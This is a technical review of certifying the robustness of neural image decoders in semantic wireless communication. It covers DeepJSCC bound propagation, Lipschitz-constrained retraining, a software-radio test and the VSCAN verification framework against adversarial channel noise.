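Many "unknown" verdicts probably concern safe inputs. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* notes that for ordinarily trained networks, verification succeeds on only a small percentage of the images that resist attack. An engineer who gets this verdict has neither a certificate nor evidence of a fault. The engineer can run a slower verifier, accept a smaller perturbation set, retrain the decoder or search for a counterexample.

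Le and colleagues' framework returns only "safe" or "unknown", although it also calculates a lower bound on the error. If that bound were above the limit, every signal in the perturbation set would cause too large an error, so the framework could return "unsafe" without extra computation.

### Activations in the DeepJSCC decoder

Existing verifiers could not process an unmodified DeepJSCC decoder, partly because of its activation function, the parametric ReLU (PReLU). PReLU leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope a, which each layer learns in training.

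The lines for an ordinary ReLU would be wrong here. If a is 0.25 and z is −2, the output is −0.5, but a lower line with slope 0 puts it at 0 or above. Such a verifier would be unsound. Le and colleagues derived new lines for unstable neurons:

(a + α(1 − a))z ≤ PReLU(z) ≤ al + (u − al)(z − l)/(u − l).

These hold for any a up to 1. α-CROWN can still adjust α between 0 and 1, which moves the lower slope between a and 1.

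A shorter derivation of the formulas above starts from PReLU(z) = az + (1 − a)ReLU(z). The first term is already linear, so only the second needs approximating, using the ordinary ReLU lines. The approximation error is therefore 1 − a times the ReLU error, so a positive slope makes verification easier. With PReLUs of slope 0.25, the true maximum in the two-neuron example is still 2, but the linear bound falls from 3 to 2.75.

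Le and colleagues could have avoided the problem by training decoders with ordinary ReLUs, but in their tests ordinary ReLUs lowered the PSNR by 1.8 to 2.2 dB and raised the mean absolute error by 23% to 29%.

### Replacing transposed convolutions

The second obstacle was the transposed convolution, a layer that enlarges the image by adding overlapping, scaled copies of a small pattern of weights called a kernel. Suppose the input is (3, 5), the kernel is (1, 2, 1), and each copy starts two places after the previous one. The first copy is (3, 6, 3) and the second is (5, 10, 5). They overlap in one place, so the output is (3, 6, 8, 10, 5).

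A transposed convolution is linear, so bound propagation can in principle handle it exactly. But a convolution's full weight matrix is too large for a graphics card's memory, so α-CROWN software uses a compact representation, and nobody had written one for transposed convolutions.

Le and colleagues replaced each transposed convolution with two simpler steps, repeating every value and then applying an ordinary convolution. In the example, repeating gives (3, 3, 5, 5), and a convolution with the kernel (1, 1) gives (3, 6, 8, 10, 5) again. They proved that these two steps are always equivalent to some transposed convolution.

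The reverse isn't true. For example, with a spacing of two, no ordinary kernel reproduces a transposed convolution with the kernel (1, 0, 1). An engineer therefore can't generally convert a decoder already in use and has to train a new one with the restricted layers. The certificate applies only to the new decoder. The restriction changed quality only slightly, raising PSNR by 0.05 dB for the smallest decoder and lowering it by 0.28 to 0.35 dB for the other two.

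### One phase rotation for all symbols

The third change was to treat the residual phase error as one rotation h shared by all symbols, instead of a separate error for each. Suppose two symbols both equal 1, and a decoder subtracts the imaginary part of one from that of the other. A rotation of up to 10° can change each imaginary part by up to 0.174, so the difference can reach 0.35 if the symbols rotate separately but is always 0 if they share the same rotation.

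To let the verifier use this, Le and colleagues add a layer in front of the decoder that multiplies the transmitted symbols by h. The symbols are fixed numbers for the image under test, so the layer is linear in the real and imaginary parts of h:

Re(hs) = Re(s)Re(h) − Im(s)Im(h)
Im(hs) = Im(s)Re(h) + Re(s)Im(h)

When DeepPoly back-substitutes through this layer, it adds the effects of h on all symbols before finding the worst rotation, so opposite effects cancel, as in the subtraction example. They can't cancel in interval propagation, because after the first layer it again stores a separate range for each symbol.

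The limits on h are slightly too wide. For a phase error of up to 10°, they include values that change the signal's amplitude by up to 1.5%, so the certificate also covers some small amplitude errors.

At an SNR of 20 dB and a phase error of up to 10°, the shared rotation lowered the bound on the smallest decoder's mean absolute error from 0.52 to 0.33. Without phase error, the bound was 0.32. The shared rotation therefore removed nearly all of the increase in the bound caused by phase uncertainty, and the rest of the bound came from noise and approximation. The noise still needs a separate range on each axis.

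These figures probably come from a decoder that Le and colleagues retrained to have a small Lipschitz constant. With ordinary training, the same design had a bound of 0.59 at 30 dB and 10°, and its bound at 20 dB should be higher because the perturbation set is larger.

The benefit grew with the number of symbols. Over all tested SNRs and phase errors, the shared rotation lowered the median bound by 32% with 32 symbols and by 41% with 256. A rough calculation supports this trend. If the coefficients in the linear bound are equal in size and random in sign, separate rotations add about 11 times as much to the bound as a shared one with 32 symbols, and about 32 times as much with 256.

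### Results with ordinary training

Le and colleagues trained three sizes of DeepJSCC system on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. They trained for 100 passes through the data at random SNRs from 1 to 13 dB. For fading channels, they trained separate versions with random phase errors of up to 30°. They wrote their own verification software and checked that its bounds on standard ReLU networks matched those of an established library.

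The table gives DeepPoly's upper bounds on the mean absolute error for a noise box of three standard deviations. The last row uses the versions trained for fading, with a separate phase error for each symbol.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent symbols | 32 | 192 | 256 |
| Decoder layers | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Parameters | 7,700 | 29,100 | 143,400 |
| Bound at 10 dB | 1.23 | above 1 | above 1 |
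| Bound at 30 dB | 0.10 | 0.19 | above 1 |
| Bound at 30 dB with phase errors up to 10° | 0.59 | above 0.6 | above 1 |

Only the small and medium decoders had useful bounds, and only at high SNRs. Even the best bound, 0.10, by itself guarantees no more than 10 dB of PSNR. Phase errors greatly increased the medium decoder's bound, which rose above 0.6 at 2.5°, the smallest non-zero error tested.

The small decoder was the easiest to verify but produced the worst images. At 10 dB, the small system's PSNR was 6.9 dB below the large one's, so its mean squared error was almost five times as high. The medium system came within 1.6 dB of the large one with about a fifth of the parameters. An engineer who chose a decoder only by its certificate at 30 dB would get much worse images in ordinary use.

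The bounds above 1 give no information, because the decoder's last layer is a sigmoid, whose output is always between 0 and 1. DeepPoly's rule for a sigmoid includes this range, so a verifier that used the rule fully would have given bounds no higher than 1. Capping the bounds at 1 would not certify anything new.

### Why the bound grows with the number of symbols

Le and colleagues attribute the large decoder's failure to its 256 latent symbols, across which the verifier accumulates too much error. Part of this growth comes from the box rather than the verifier. If an output sums n noisy values, each weighted by 1/√n, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes it by about σ, whatever n is. But a box of half-width 3σ includes the case where every noise value is 3σ in the same direction, which changes the output by 3σ√n. That is 24σ for the small decoder's 64 real axes and 68σ for the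 large decoder's 512.

These numbers are the true worst cases in the box, so a tighter verifier would not reduce them, but a different perturbation set would. With 512 axes and 99% coverage, the output can change by 97σ in a box but only by 24σ in an energy ball. DeepPoly's formula for the ball is no harder to compute, so for ordinary receiver noise a ball might give much better certificates than those in the table.

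The verifier also adds its own error, because a larger box makes more neurons unstable. Suppose the input to a ReLU is 0.5 without noise, and the box lets it vary by ±1. Its range is −0.5 to 1.5, and the upper line lies as much as 0.375 above the ReLU. If the box were half as wide, the range would be 0 to 1, so the neuron would be stable and the verifier would add no error there. This may explain why a few decibels can make a useless bound useful.

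Later layers multiply these errors by their weights and add new ones. According to *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, linear relaxation can't certify meaningful robustness for networks with more than about ten layers. Le and colleagues' decoders have only four or five layers, so depth alone doesn't explain the failure.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the latent dimension either. The large decoder has a third more symbols than the medium one, but it also has an extra layer and nearly five times the parameters. Retraining the large decoder for a small Lipschitz constant lowered its bound at 30 dB to 0.08 with the same 256 symbols, so the weights mattered at least as much as the number of symbols.

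### Rounding errors

The proofs behind DeepPoly assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Suppose the correct upper bound on an error is 0.1004 and the computer keeps three significant digits. Rounding to the nearest value gives 0.100, which is too low, and the verifier could wrongly certify that the error never exceeds 0.100.

Singh and colleagues account for floating-point rounding errors by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. They also replace the slopes and constants of the lines with small intervals, because the computer can't store them exactly. These changes widen the bounds slightly but keep them sound for floating-point calculations.

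Le and colleagues describe no such precaution. Single-precision numbers have about seven significant digits, so ordinary rounding is unlikely to matter when the bound is well below the limit. When the bound is close to the limit, an engineer should add a safety margin or recompute the bound with directed rounding. The receiver may also add numbers in a different order from the verifier, and the margin would have to cover the resulting difference.

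### Attention layers

Le and colleagues leave newer, attention-based versions of DeepJSCC for future work. An attention layer computes weights from the received signal and multiplies them by other values that also come from the signal. The lines for ReLU and PReLU don't cover these products because they only apply to functions of one variable.

Products also have linear bounds. If x and y both lie between −r and r, then xy is at most r(y − x) + r². At x = y = 0, this bound is too high by r², which is 1 for r = 1 and 0.01 for r = 0.1. Such bounds can work well for small disturbances but become very loose for large ones.

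Attention also creates a new dependency problem, because the weights always add up to 1. Suppose two weights each lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and the two values they multiply both equal 10. Their weighted sum is always 10, but bounding each weight separately allows anything from 6 to 14.

Xu and colleagues note that the wider family of linear-relaxation methods can handle transformers, so attention doesn't rule out a certificate. But nobody has shown that the bounds would be tight enough for an attention-based DeepJSCC decoder over a realistic range of noise. Transformer decoders for ordinary codes, such as ECCT and CrossMPT, are harder to certify because their syndrome input has jumps.

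## Training smoother decoders and testing the certificate over the air

Bound propagation could not prove a useful error limit for the large DeepJSCC decoder after ordinary training. Le and colleagues therefore retrained their decoders to have smaller Lipschitz constants, which made the large decoder certifiable but lowered its image quality. They then compared its certified error limits with the errors on a real radio link.

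### Multiplying the layers' constants

There is no known fast way to calculate a network's exact Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. With three layers, even approximating the constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025).

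An upper bound is easy to find. If one layer magnifies changes at most threefold and the next at most twofold, the two together magnify them at most sixfold. For a network with L layers, the product

K = K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L

is therefore at least as large as the true constant. For a linear layer, including a convolution, the constant is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1, and so does a PReLU with a slope between −1 and 1. In Le and colleagues' decoder, copying each pixel into a two-by-two block has a constant of 2, because four equal changes together have twice the length of one. The final sigmoid has a constant of 1/4, its steepest slope.

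The product is exact for the two-neuron network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The first layer's weights stretch every vector by √2, and the final sum stretches it by at most √2, so K is 2. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 with x₂ at 0 raises y by 2, so no smaller K would work. Every point in the input box is within √2 of the centre, where y is 0, so y is at most 2√2, or about 2.83. This is slightly better than the bound of 3 from linear relaxation, but the true maximum is 2.

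Software usually estimates each spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix and its transpose until the most stretched direction dominates. Suppose a matrix triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. If the iteration starts from the direction (0.1, 0.995), the estimate is 1.04 at first, 2.14 after one step and 2.98 after two. The estimate approaches the true norm of 3 from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too low. For this reason, *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (2026) warns that a finite number of steps doesn't give a certified bound.

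### Why the product is loose

The product of the layer norms is calculated as if the change that one layer magnifies most were also the change that the next layer magnifies most. Consider f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x). Its slope is 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. But the first layer's norm is √13 and the second's is √2, which gives a product of about 5.1.

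Inactive neurons can make the gap much larger. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always zero and the true constant is 0, but the product is a million. They cite measurements on larger networks in which the product was too large by a factor of 100 to more than 10²⁰.

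The product also depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but can raise the product. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best scaling of a small digit classifier and lowered its bound from 26.8 to 21.9 in 31 seconds. Semidefinite programming, a more complex method, reached 17.9 in nearly five minutes. It uses the fact that a ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1, which the product doesn't use, as *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out. PReLUs can be rescaled in the same way, so an engineer could also tighten the product for the DeepJSCC decoder without retraining it.

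Training can remove much of the looseness in the bound. Suppose one linear layer multiplies a coordinate by 10 and the next divides it by 10, leaving the others unchanged. Together they have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product of their separate constants is 10. If training penalises this product, gradient descent can bring both scaling factors towards 1 without affecting the output. Kuang and colleagues prove that for a chain of linear layers that reproduces its input, the smallest possible product equals the true constant. They argue that large nonlinear networks behave similarly, because many different sets of weights compute nearly the same function.

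### GloRo training

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) introduced GloRo, a training method for classifiers that adds a "cannot certify" output to the usual classes. Suppose the score for red is 5, the score for green is 3, and each score has a constant of 2. If the disturbance has a length of at most 0.4, red can fall by at most 0.8 and green can rise by at most 0.8, so red stays ahead. If the disturbance can reach 0.6, green may overtake red, and the network outputs "cannot certify". Training treats that output as a mistake, which favors small constants and large differences between scores.

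Leino and colleagues then searched for pairs of inputs whose difference the trained networks magnified most. The largest magnification they found was 83% of the product bound for handwritten digits, 70% for CIFAR-10 and 47% for a harder image collection. The true constant must lie between that magnification and the bound, so the bound was fairly tight.

A DeepJSCC decoder has no classes, so Le and colleagues penalise K directly. Let s be the transmitted symbols, ŝ the received ones, and r the greatest distance between them in the perturbation set. The decoded image then changes by at most Kr. For an image x with n colour values, the triangle inequality gives

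√MSE(x, D(ŝ)) ≤ √MSE(x, D(s)) + Kr/√n,

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first term on the right is the error without noise, and the second is the most that noise can add. Le and colleagues penalise the square of the second term, with a different constant factor:

loss = MSE(x, D(ŝ)) + λ(Kr)²/(2k).

Here k is the number of complex symbols and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a noise box of half-width κσ, r is √(2k)·κσ, so the penalty simplifies to λK²κ²σ². For fading channels, r becomes √k(2 sin(δ/2) + √2κσ), where the 2 sin(δ/2) term accounts for the phase error.

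According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), Yoshida and Miyato had already penalised the sum of the squared spectral norms in 2017. The DeepJSCC penalty uses their product instead and increases with the size of the expected disturbance.

Le and colleagues retrained only the decoders of ordinarily trained systems, for 20 passes through the data. They set λ to 0.0001, because larger values ruined the images and smaller ones left K unchanged. They used ten steps of power iteration per update, so their values of K may be slightly too low. Their certificates come from bound propagation, not from K, so any underestimate doesn't invalidate them.

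### Tighter bounds and blurrier images

The product bound fell from 215.6 to 25.5 for the large decoder and from 41.9 to 6.5 for the small one, mostly within the first five passes. Both decoders had already been trained on noisy channels, which Zhang and colleagues had argued would make decoders smooth. The table gives the drop in image quality and DeepPoly's upper bound on the mean absolute error at 30 dB without phase error.

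| Decoder | Loss of PSNR | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.72 dB | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 1.14 dB | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Large | 2.01 dB | above 1 | 0.08 |

A 2.01 dB loss is a 59% increase in mean squared error. At 10 dB, the small decoder's bound fell from 1.23 to 0.53, but the large decoder's fell only to 0.85, which is still useless.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable if the encoder stays fixed. Two images that differ only in whether a four-pixel lamp is red or green are √8 ≈ 2.83 apart. A decoder with K = 215.6 can reproduce both exactly if their latent symbols are at least 0.013 apart, but one with K = 25.5 needs a distance of at least 0.11. If the encoder has placed the symbols closer together than that, the decoder must blur the difference. Retraining the encoder as well might reduce the loss, because it could move the symbols for important images further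 apart.

The small decoder lost quality without improving its bound at 30 dB. Le and colleagues attribute this to the noise box, which training cannot shrink. But a less sensitive decoder's output should vary less over the same box. A likelier explanation is that most of the 0.10 is error that remains without noise, since 32 symbols can't represent every detail of an image.

The medium decoder may be the better choice for an engineer who needs a certificate. After retraining, it had the same bound at 30 dB as the large decoder, though its PSNR was about 0.7 dB lower.

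### Certified cases with a phase error of 10 degrees

Le and colleagues also counted how often they could certify the large decoder with phase errors of up to 10°. They tested 350 cases, combining ten images, five SNRs from 10 to 30 dB and seven error limits from 0.25 to 0.40. With the retrained decoder, they certified 192 cases when they described the phase error as one rotation shared by all symbols, and 19 when they allowed a separate rotation for each symbol. Without retraining, they certified none with either description.

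The count of 192 is a weak indicator of image quality, since an image with a mean absolute error of 0.25 has a PSNR of at most 12 dB, and one with an error of 0.40 has at most 8 dB. The 350 cases come from only 50 bounds, each compared with seven limits, so a bound of 0.24 counts as seven successes and a bound of 0.39 counts as one. As few as 28 of the bounds could account for all 192 successes.

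### What the Lipschitz constant proves by itself

Even after retraining, the large decoder's K is too big to give a useful certificate without bound propagation. At 30 dB, σ is 0.0224, and the corners of the three-sigma box for 256 symbols are at a distance of

r = √512 × 3 × 0.0224 = 1.52.

With K = 25.5, the decoded image can change by at most 38.7 in Euclidean norm. Dividing by √3072 gives a root-mean-square change of at most 0.70 per colour value, on top of the error without noise. A decoder that always outputs mid-grey never has an error above 0.5, so this guarantee is worthless. DeepPoly's bound for the same decoder and box is 0.08, including the error without noise. The tighter guarantee therefore comes mostly from the layer-by-layer calculation, and retraining helps mainly by making that calculation tighter.

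Replacing the box with the energy ball that covers 99% of noise vectors lowers the Lipschitz bound on the root-mean-square change from 0.70 to 0.25.

To bring the limit for the box down to 0.08, K would have to be below 2.9. A decoder that can output both an all-black and an all-white image needs a K of at least 1.73, because these images are 55.4 apart, while two transmissions of 256 symbols with average power 1 can be at most 32 apart. This leaves some room in principle, but the experiments with λ suggest that a much smaller K would seriously damage the images, at least with this decoder and a fixed encoder.

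### Autoencoders with a built-in limit

An engineer can also set K before training instead of penalising it. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, did this for networks that encode an image as a small Gaussian cloud and decode a random point from it. They adjusted each weight matrix so that it didn't stretch any vector, then multiplied the layer's output by a chosen factor. Three layers with a factor of 2 each, for example, give a network whose K is at most 8.

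The useful constants were between about 5 and 10. Smaller constants harmed the images too much, and larger constants made the networks no more robust than ordinary networks. The guarantees are weak. For typical settings with both constants at 5, Barrett and colleagues' formulas guarantee that changing a handwritten digit by a total length of 0.22 will change the decoded image by at most 8, with a probability of at least one half. For a 784-pixel image, a change of 8 is a root-mean-square change of 0.29 per pixel. With both constants at 10, the permitted input change falls to 0.05. In their tests, the networks tolerated larger changes than the formulas guarantee.

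Kuang and colleagues imposed a stricter limit, a constant of 1 for the encoder and decoder together, using a distance measure learned from the data. On handwritten digits, existing methods did about as well as principal component analysis, a linear form of compression, or worse. Replacing each value v inside the network with the pair (cos v, sin v) lowered the mean squared error by 12% to 24% compared with principal component analysis. This replacement preserves small distances exactly, so no neuron becomes inactive and the product bound stays tighter. Nobody has shown that the replacement works as well for DeepJSCC, where the decoder also has to handle channel noise.

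Limiting every layer can also be too restrictive. *Improved Model based Deep Learning using Monotone Operator Learning (MOL)* (2021) reports that doing so gave poor results in image reconstruction. The study instead penalised the greatest magnification that a short search found near the training images. This leaves the network more freedom but doesn't prove a limit on the magnification, because the search can miss the worst case.

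Other methods make networks smoother for different purposes. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) also sets a lower limit on how much the decoder stretches distances, to preserve the geometry of the data. *Robust Deep Joint Source Channel Coding for Task-Oriented Semantic Communications* (2025) improves classification accuracy with a smoothing penalty that depends on the noise level. In *Noise-Regularized Training for Learned Image Compression* (2026), training with noise reduced the encoder's measured sensitivity by about 12%, averaged over 64 random directions per image. This average is not a certificate, because an attacker would choose the most sensitive direction.

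Lipschitz analysis also applies to other parts of a receiver. *An Adaptive and Robust Deep Learning Framework* (2022) studies a channel estimator that alternates between a linear step and a neural network. The linear step has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the two steps together have the same Lipschitz bound as the network alone. If that bound is below 1, repeating the two steps always converges to a single estimate.

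### The radio test

Le and colleagues tested the certificate on hardware by sending images between two inexpensive software-defined radios at 915 MHz. The link used orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), which sends many symbols at once on neighbouring frequencies, called tones. Every fourth tone of the 512 carried a known pilot symbol, and 256 of the others carried the latent symbols. The receiver estimated the channel from the pilots and corrected each tone's amplitude and phase.

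Le and colleagues first sent 300 test frames to measure the link. The SNR was 27.4 dB, and 99% of the phase errors on individual tones were below 5.4°. They used these two figures to calculate an error bound for one image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then sent each image 30 times.

None of the 300 transmissions exceeded its bound. The largest mean absolute error was 0.082, for an image with a bound of 0.128. For each of the ten images, the largest observed error was between 38% and 65% of its bound. Repeated transmissions of the same image gave almost identical errors, which suggests most of the error came from the encoder and decoder rather than random noise. Even on this good link, an error of 0.082 means the PSNR was at most 21.7 dB.

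The result is encouraging evidence that the decoder works on real radios, but many of the received signals may have been outside the certified set, since Gaussian noise stays within three standard deviations on all 512 axes in only about a quarter of frames. The share inside the set could be higher, because noise also rotates the symbols, so some of it may be counted twice, once as noise and again in the measured phase errors. Le and colleagues stored the received frames and knew the transmitted symbols, so they could have checked whether each frame was inside the set, but they report only the image errors.

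The choice of phase description also matters here, because the receiver corrected each tone separately and could leave a different phase error on each. Only the larger set, which allows a separate rotation for each tone, covers such errors.

The test included no attacker, and ordinary noise is unlikely to produce the most harmful disturbance in the set. The gap between the observed errors and the bounds therefore doesn't measure how loose the bounds are. Searching the set for the most harmful disturbance would give a better estimate. The test also used only ten images on one link. Even if they had been a random sample, ten successes could not rule out with 95% confidence that errors would exceed the bounds for a quarter of other images on the same link.

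### Renewing the certificate when the channel changes

A certificate calculated for 27.4 dB and 5.4° no longer applies if the SNR falls or the phase error grows. DeepPoly can recalculate it in about 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card, which Le and colleagues say takes much less computation than the transmission it covers.

Calculating one bound takes about 0.1 seconds, roughly 350 times as long as sending a frame in the radio test. Each frame has 576 samples, not counting the preamble, and takes 0.29 milliseconds to send at two million samples per second. In 0.1 seconds, a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves three metres, or about nine wavelengths at 915 MHz. Fading can change greatly within half a wavelength, so the new certificate may be out of date before it is ready. A small processor in a phone or car would probably take even longer to calculate it.

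The Lipschitz bound is much faster to update than DeepPoly's and doesn't require the original image, because the Lipschitz constant K applies to every pair of inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* explains that when a network's constant is known, providing a certificate takes only as much computation as running the network once. If K were calculated in advance, a DeepJSCC receiver would only have to multiply it by the new radius r.

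This simple bound is already useful for the small decoder. With K = 6.5 and an energy ball that covers 99% of noise vectors, noise at 30 dB changes any decoded image by at most 0.025 per colour value (root mean square). The limit is 0.08 at 20 dB and 0.25 at 10 dB. A phase error of 5.4° could add another 0.06. These limits hold only if K comes from fully converged power iteration, and they cover only changes that the channel causes.

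## Verifying the encoder, channel, decoder and task model together

A certificate for the decoder alone can miss detail that the encoder has lost. It also covers only the decoded image, although the car acts on the classifier's label. An engineer can address both problems by proving one property of the whole chain, or by proving properties of each stage separately and combining the results. Some encoder properties do not require a verifier.

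### The power limit and the distance between codewords

In DeepJSCC, as Le and colleagues describe it, the encoder's last layer enforces the power limit by construction. If z is the list of k complex numbers that enters this layer, the layer can output

s = √k · z/‖z‖.

The average power of s is exactly 1 for every image, whatever the network's weights, as long as z isn't zero.

The power guarantee depends on what the normalization layer averages over. *List Autoencoder* (2021) describes a block that gives the symbols zero mean and unit variance. If software computes these statistics over a batch of messages, only the batch as a whole is sure to meet the power limit, and one message may use a power of 1.5 while another uses 0.5. Computing them separately for each message makes every message meet the average limit, but neither method limits peak power. One of 256 symbols could carry all the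 power, which would put it 24 dB above the average, and a real amplifier would clip it.

For an encoder that sends only a few bits, an engineer can list every codeword and find the smallest Euclidean distance d between any two. A receiver that picks the nearest codeword then corrects every disturbance shorter than d/2, because the received signal is less than d/2 from the right codeword and, by the triangle inequality, more than d/2 from every other codeword.

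In *Learning Binary Autoencoder-Based Codes with Progressive Training*, Ninkovic and Vukobratovic (2025) did this for a learned code that sends four bits as seven symbols of ±1. For the first 95 of 150 training passes, the encoder could output any value between −1 and 1. For the remaining 55, they replaced each output with its sign. The 16 resulting codewords had a minimum distance of 3. Each codeword differed from seven others in three places, from seven in four places and from one in all seven places, as in the Hamming code. With nearest-codeword decoding, the learned code therefore has the same √3 guarantee, about 1.73.

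No encoder could improve much on this. For 16 codewords with the same energy, the squared distances between pairs average at most 2 × 16 × 7/15, or 14.9. The smallest distance therefore can't exceed √14.9, or 3.86, and the guaranteed radius can't exceed half of that, or 1.93.

The √3 guarantee holds for the nearest-codeword decoder but doesn't automatically apply to the learned one. Ninkovic and Vukobratovic tested their learned decoder on a million random messages and found almost the same error rate as with nearest-codeword decoding. A proof would have taken less work, because their channel only flips bits and they could have run the decoder on all 128 possible received words.

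Their decoder also has an exact guarantee for raw symbols, because it has no nonlinear layers before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. Each message's score is a linear function of the received signal, with weights w and a constant b. If the transmitter sends codeword x_c, the shortest disturbance that lets message m catch up with the right message c has length

((w_c − w_m)·x_c + b_c − b_m)/‖w_c − w_m‖.

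If all 240 of these values are positive, the smallest is the largest disturbance that the decoder is certain to withstand.

The same comparison of distances works for real-valued codewords. *Learning Robust Representations for Communications over Noisy Channels* (2024) compared two autoencoders this way. One spread its codewords almost evenly over a sphere. The other left uneven gaps between them and performed less consistently.

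The number of codewords doubles with each added bit. Four bits give 120 pairs to compare, while 20 bits give about 550 billion. For a code with 100-bit blocks, *LEARN Codes* (2018) compared only ten-bit messages, which takes 523,776 pairs, and stated that the minimum distance carries over to the whole block. That doesn't follow for every recurrent encoder, because the output depends on the encoder's memory of earlier bits. If two long messages first differ at bit 50, the encoder's memory at that point may be one that never occurred in the ten-bit comparison. The method is infeasible for images, since a 32-by-32 colour image can take 256^3072 forms.

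### Bounding the noise from a trained attacker

Le and colleagues built VSCAN, a framework for semantic communication that covers the encoder, channel, decoder and classifier with one proof. Their attacker doesn't know which image the transmitter is sending. It trains a small network, the generator, to turn a list of random numbers between −1 and 1, called the trigger, into noise for the transmitted features.

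VSCAN first calculates how large this noise can get. It writes the generator as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU with an input z between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, gets an output h and a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ a·u, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These inequalities force h to be 0 when a is 0 and to equal z when a is 1. The program therefore describes the ReLU exactly, whereas a linear relaxation would also allow other values of h.

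VSCAN adds the attacker's power limit as a constraint, nⱼ² ≤ ρ, where nⱼ is the noise on feature j. It then uses a solver to find the smallest and largest value of each nⱼ over a chosen range of triggers. Le and colleagues use a solver that accepts squared terms, although each limit is equivalent to the linear constraint −√ρ ≤ nⱼ ≤ √ρ.

The resulting ranges form a box that includes noise vectors the generator cannot produce. Suppose a generator with one trigger value r outputs ReLU(r) on the first feature and ReLU(−r) on the second. Each output can reach 1, so the box contains the point (1, 1), but the generator cannot produce that point because one of the two outputs is always zero.

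### One network from the blurred image to the label

VSCAN next joins all the stages into one network. For a picture of a red traffic light, the stages are:

1. Blur the image with strength s.
2. Encode it into features.
3. Add the attacker's noise n and the receiver noise ε.
4. Decode the image.
5. Compute the classifier's scores for red, green and yellow.

The inputs to this network are s, n and ε. In Le and colleagues' example, s lies between 0 and 1, each value of n between −0.5 and 0.5, and each value of ε between −0.01 and 0.01. In their experiments, they truncated ε at three standard deviations.

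Blur can be described by one number, its strength, because each pixel changes linearly from its original value to its fully blurred value. A pixel that starts at 0.9 and blurs to 0.5 has the value 0.7 at half strength. If every pixel could vary separately, a 784-pixel clothing picture would add 784 inputs to the problem instead of one.

VSCAN tries to prove that the final label matches the classifier's label for the original image. It first searches for a counterexample. If it finds harmful noise in the box, it checks whether some trigger in the chosen range leads to the same kind of failure, because the generator may be unable to produce that noise. If the search finds no counterexample, VSCAN runs a complete verifier.

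### How a complete verifier searches

Leading complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases only where a quick bound is too loose.

The two-neuron network from the section on bound propagation is y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Linear relaxation gives y ≤ 3, which doesn't prove the property y ≤ 2.5, so the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If it is negative, the first ReLU outputs 0 and y is at most 2, so this case needs no further work. If it is positive, the bound is still 3, and the verifier splits again on the sign of x₁ − x₂. The bound is 2 in both of these cases, which completes the proof with three final cases instead of four. In a large network, proving the property for one case early can remove millions of further cases at once.

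VSCAN can use either of two complete verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which took first and second place in the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues report. When α,β-CROWN splits a problem into cases, it uses the condition that defines each case to tighten its bounds. For example, in the case where x₁ ≤ x₂, the separate ranges of x₁ and x₂ alone would allow x₁ − x₂ to reach 2. Adding x₂ − x₁, which is never negative in this case, gives the true maximum, 0.

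NeuralSAT uses a method from logic solvers. If it finds, for example, that no counterexample can have neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off, it records a rule against that combination and skips every later case that contains it.

A recent addition to α,β-CROWN removes parts of the input region before splitting. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou et al., 2025) reports up to 96% fewer cases on some problems. For example, in the two-neuron network, linear relaxation gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, so the property y ≤ 2.5 already holds wherever x₁ is at most 0.5. On the remaining quarter of the box, the relaxation is tighter and gives y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, so the verifier proves the property without splitting on any neuron.

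The competition also gives some evidence that these tools are sound. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore escape the penalty if no tool finds an input that refutes it.

### Results for 600 properties

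Le and colleagues tested VSCAN on ten FashionMNIST clothing images and ten CIFAR-10 photographs, one from each class. They combined each image with ten trigger ranges and three power limits, from −10 to −5 dB relative to the features, which gave 300 properties per dataset.

VSCAN proved 263 of the 600 properties, disproved 291 with counterexamples and left 46 undecided. It disproved 59 of the 300 properties for clothing but 232 of the 300 for photographs. At most 68 of the photograph properties can therefore be true, so at least 195 of the 263 proofs concern clothing.

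A standard gradient attack also broke 291 properties. Running the generator on random triggers broke 241 on average. For clothing, random sampling found 13 of the 59 failures, so an engineer who tested the link only against the attacker's typical noise would have missed most of them.

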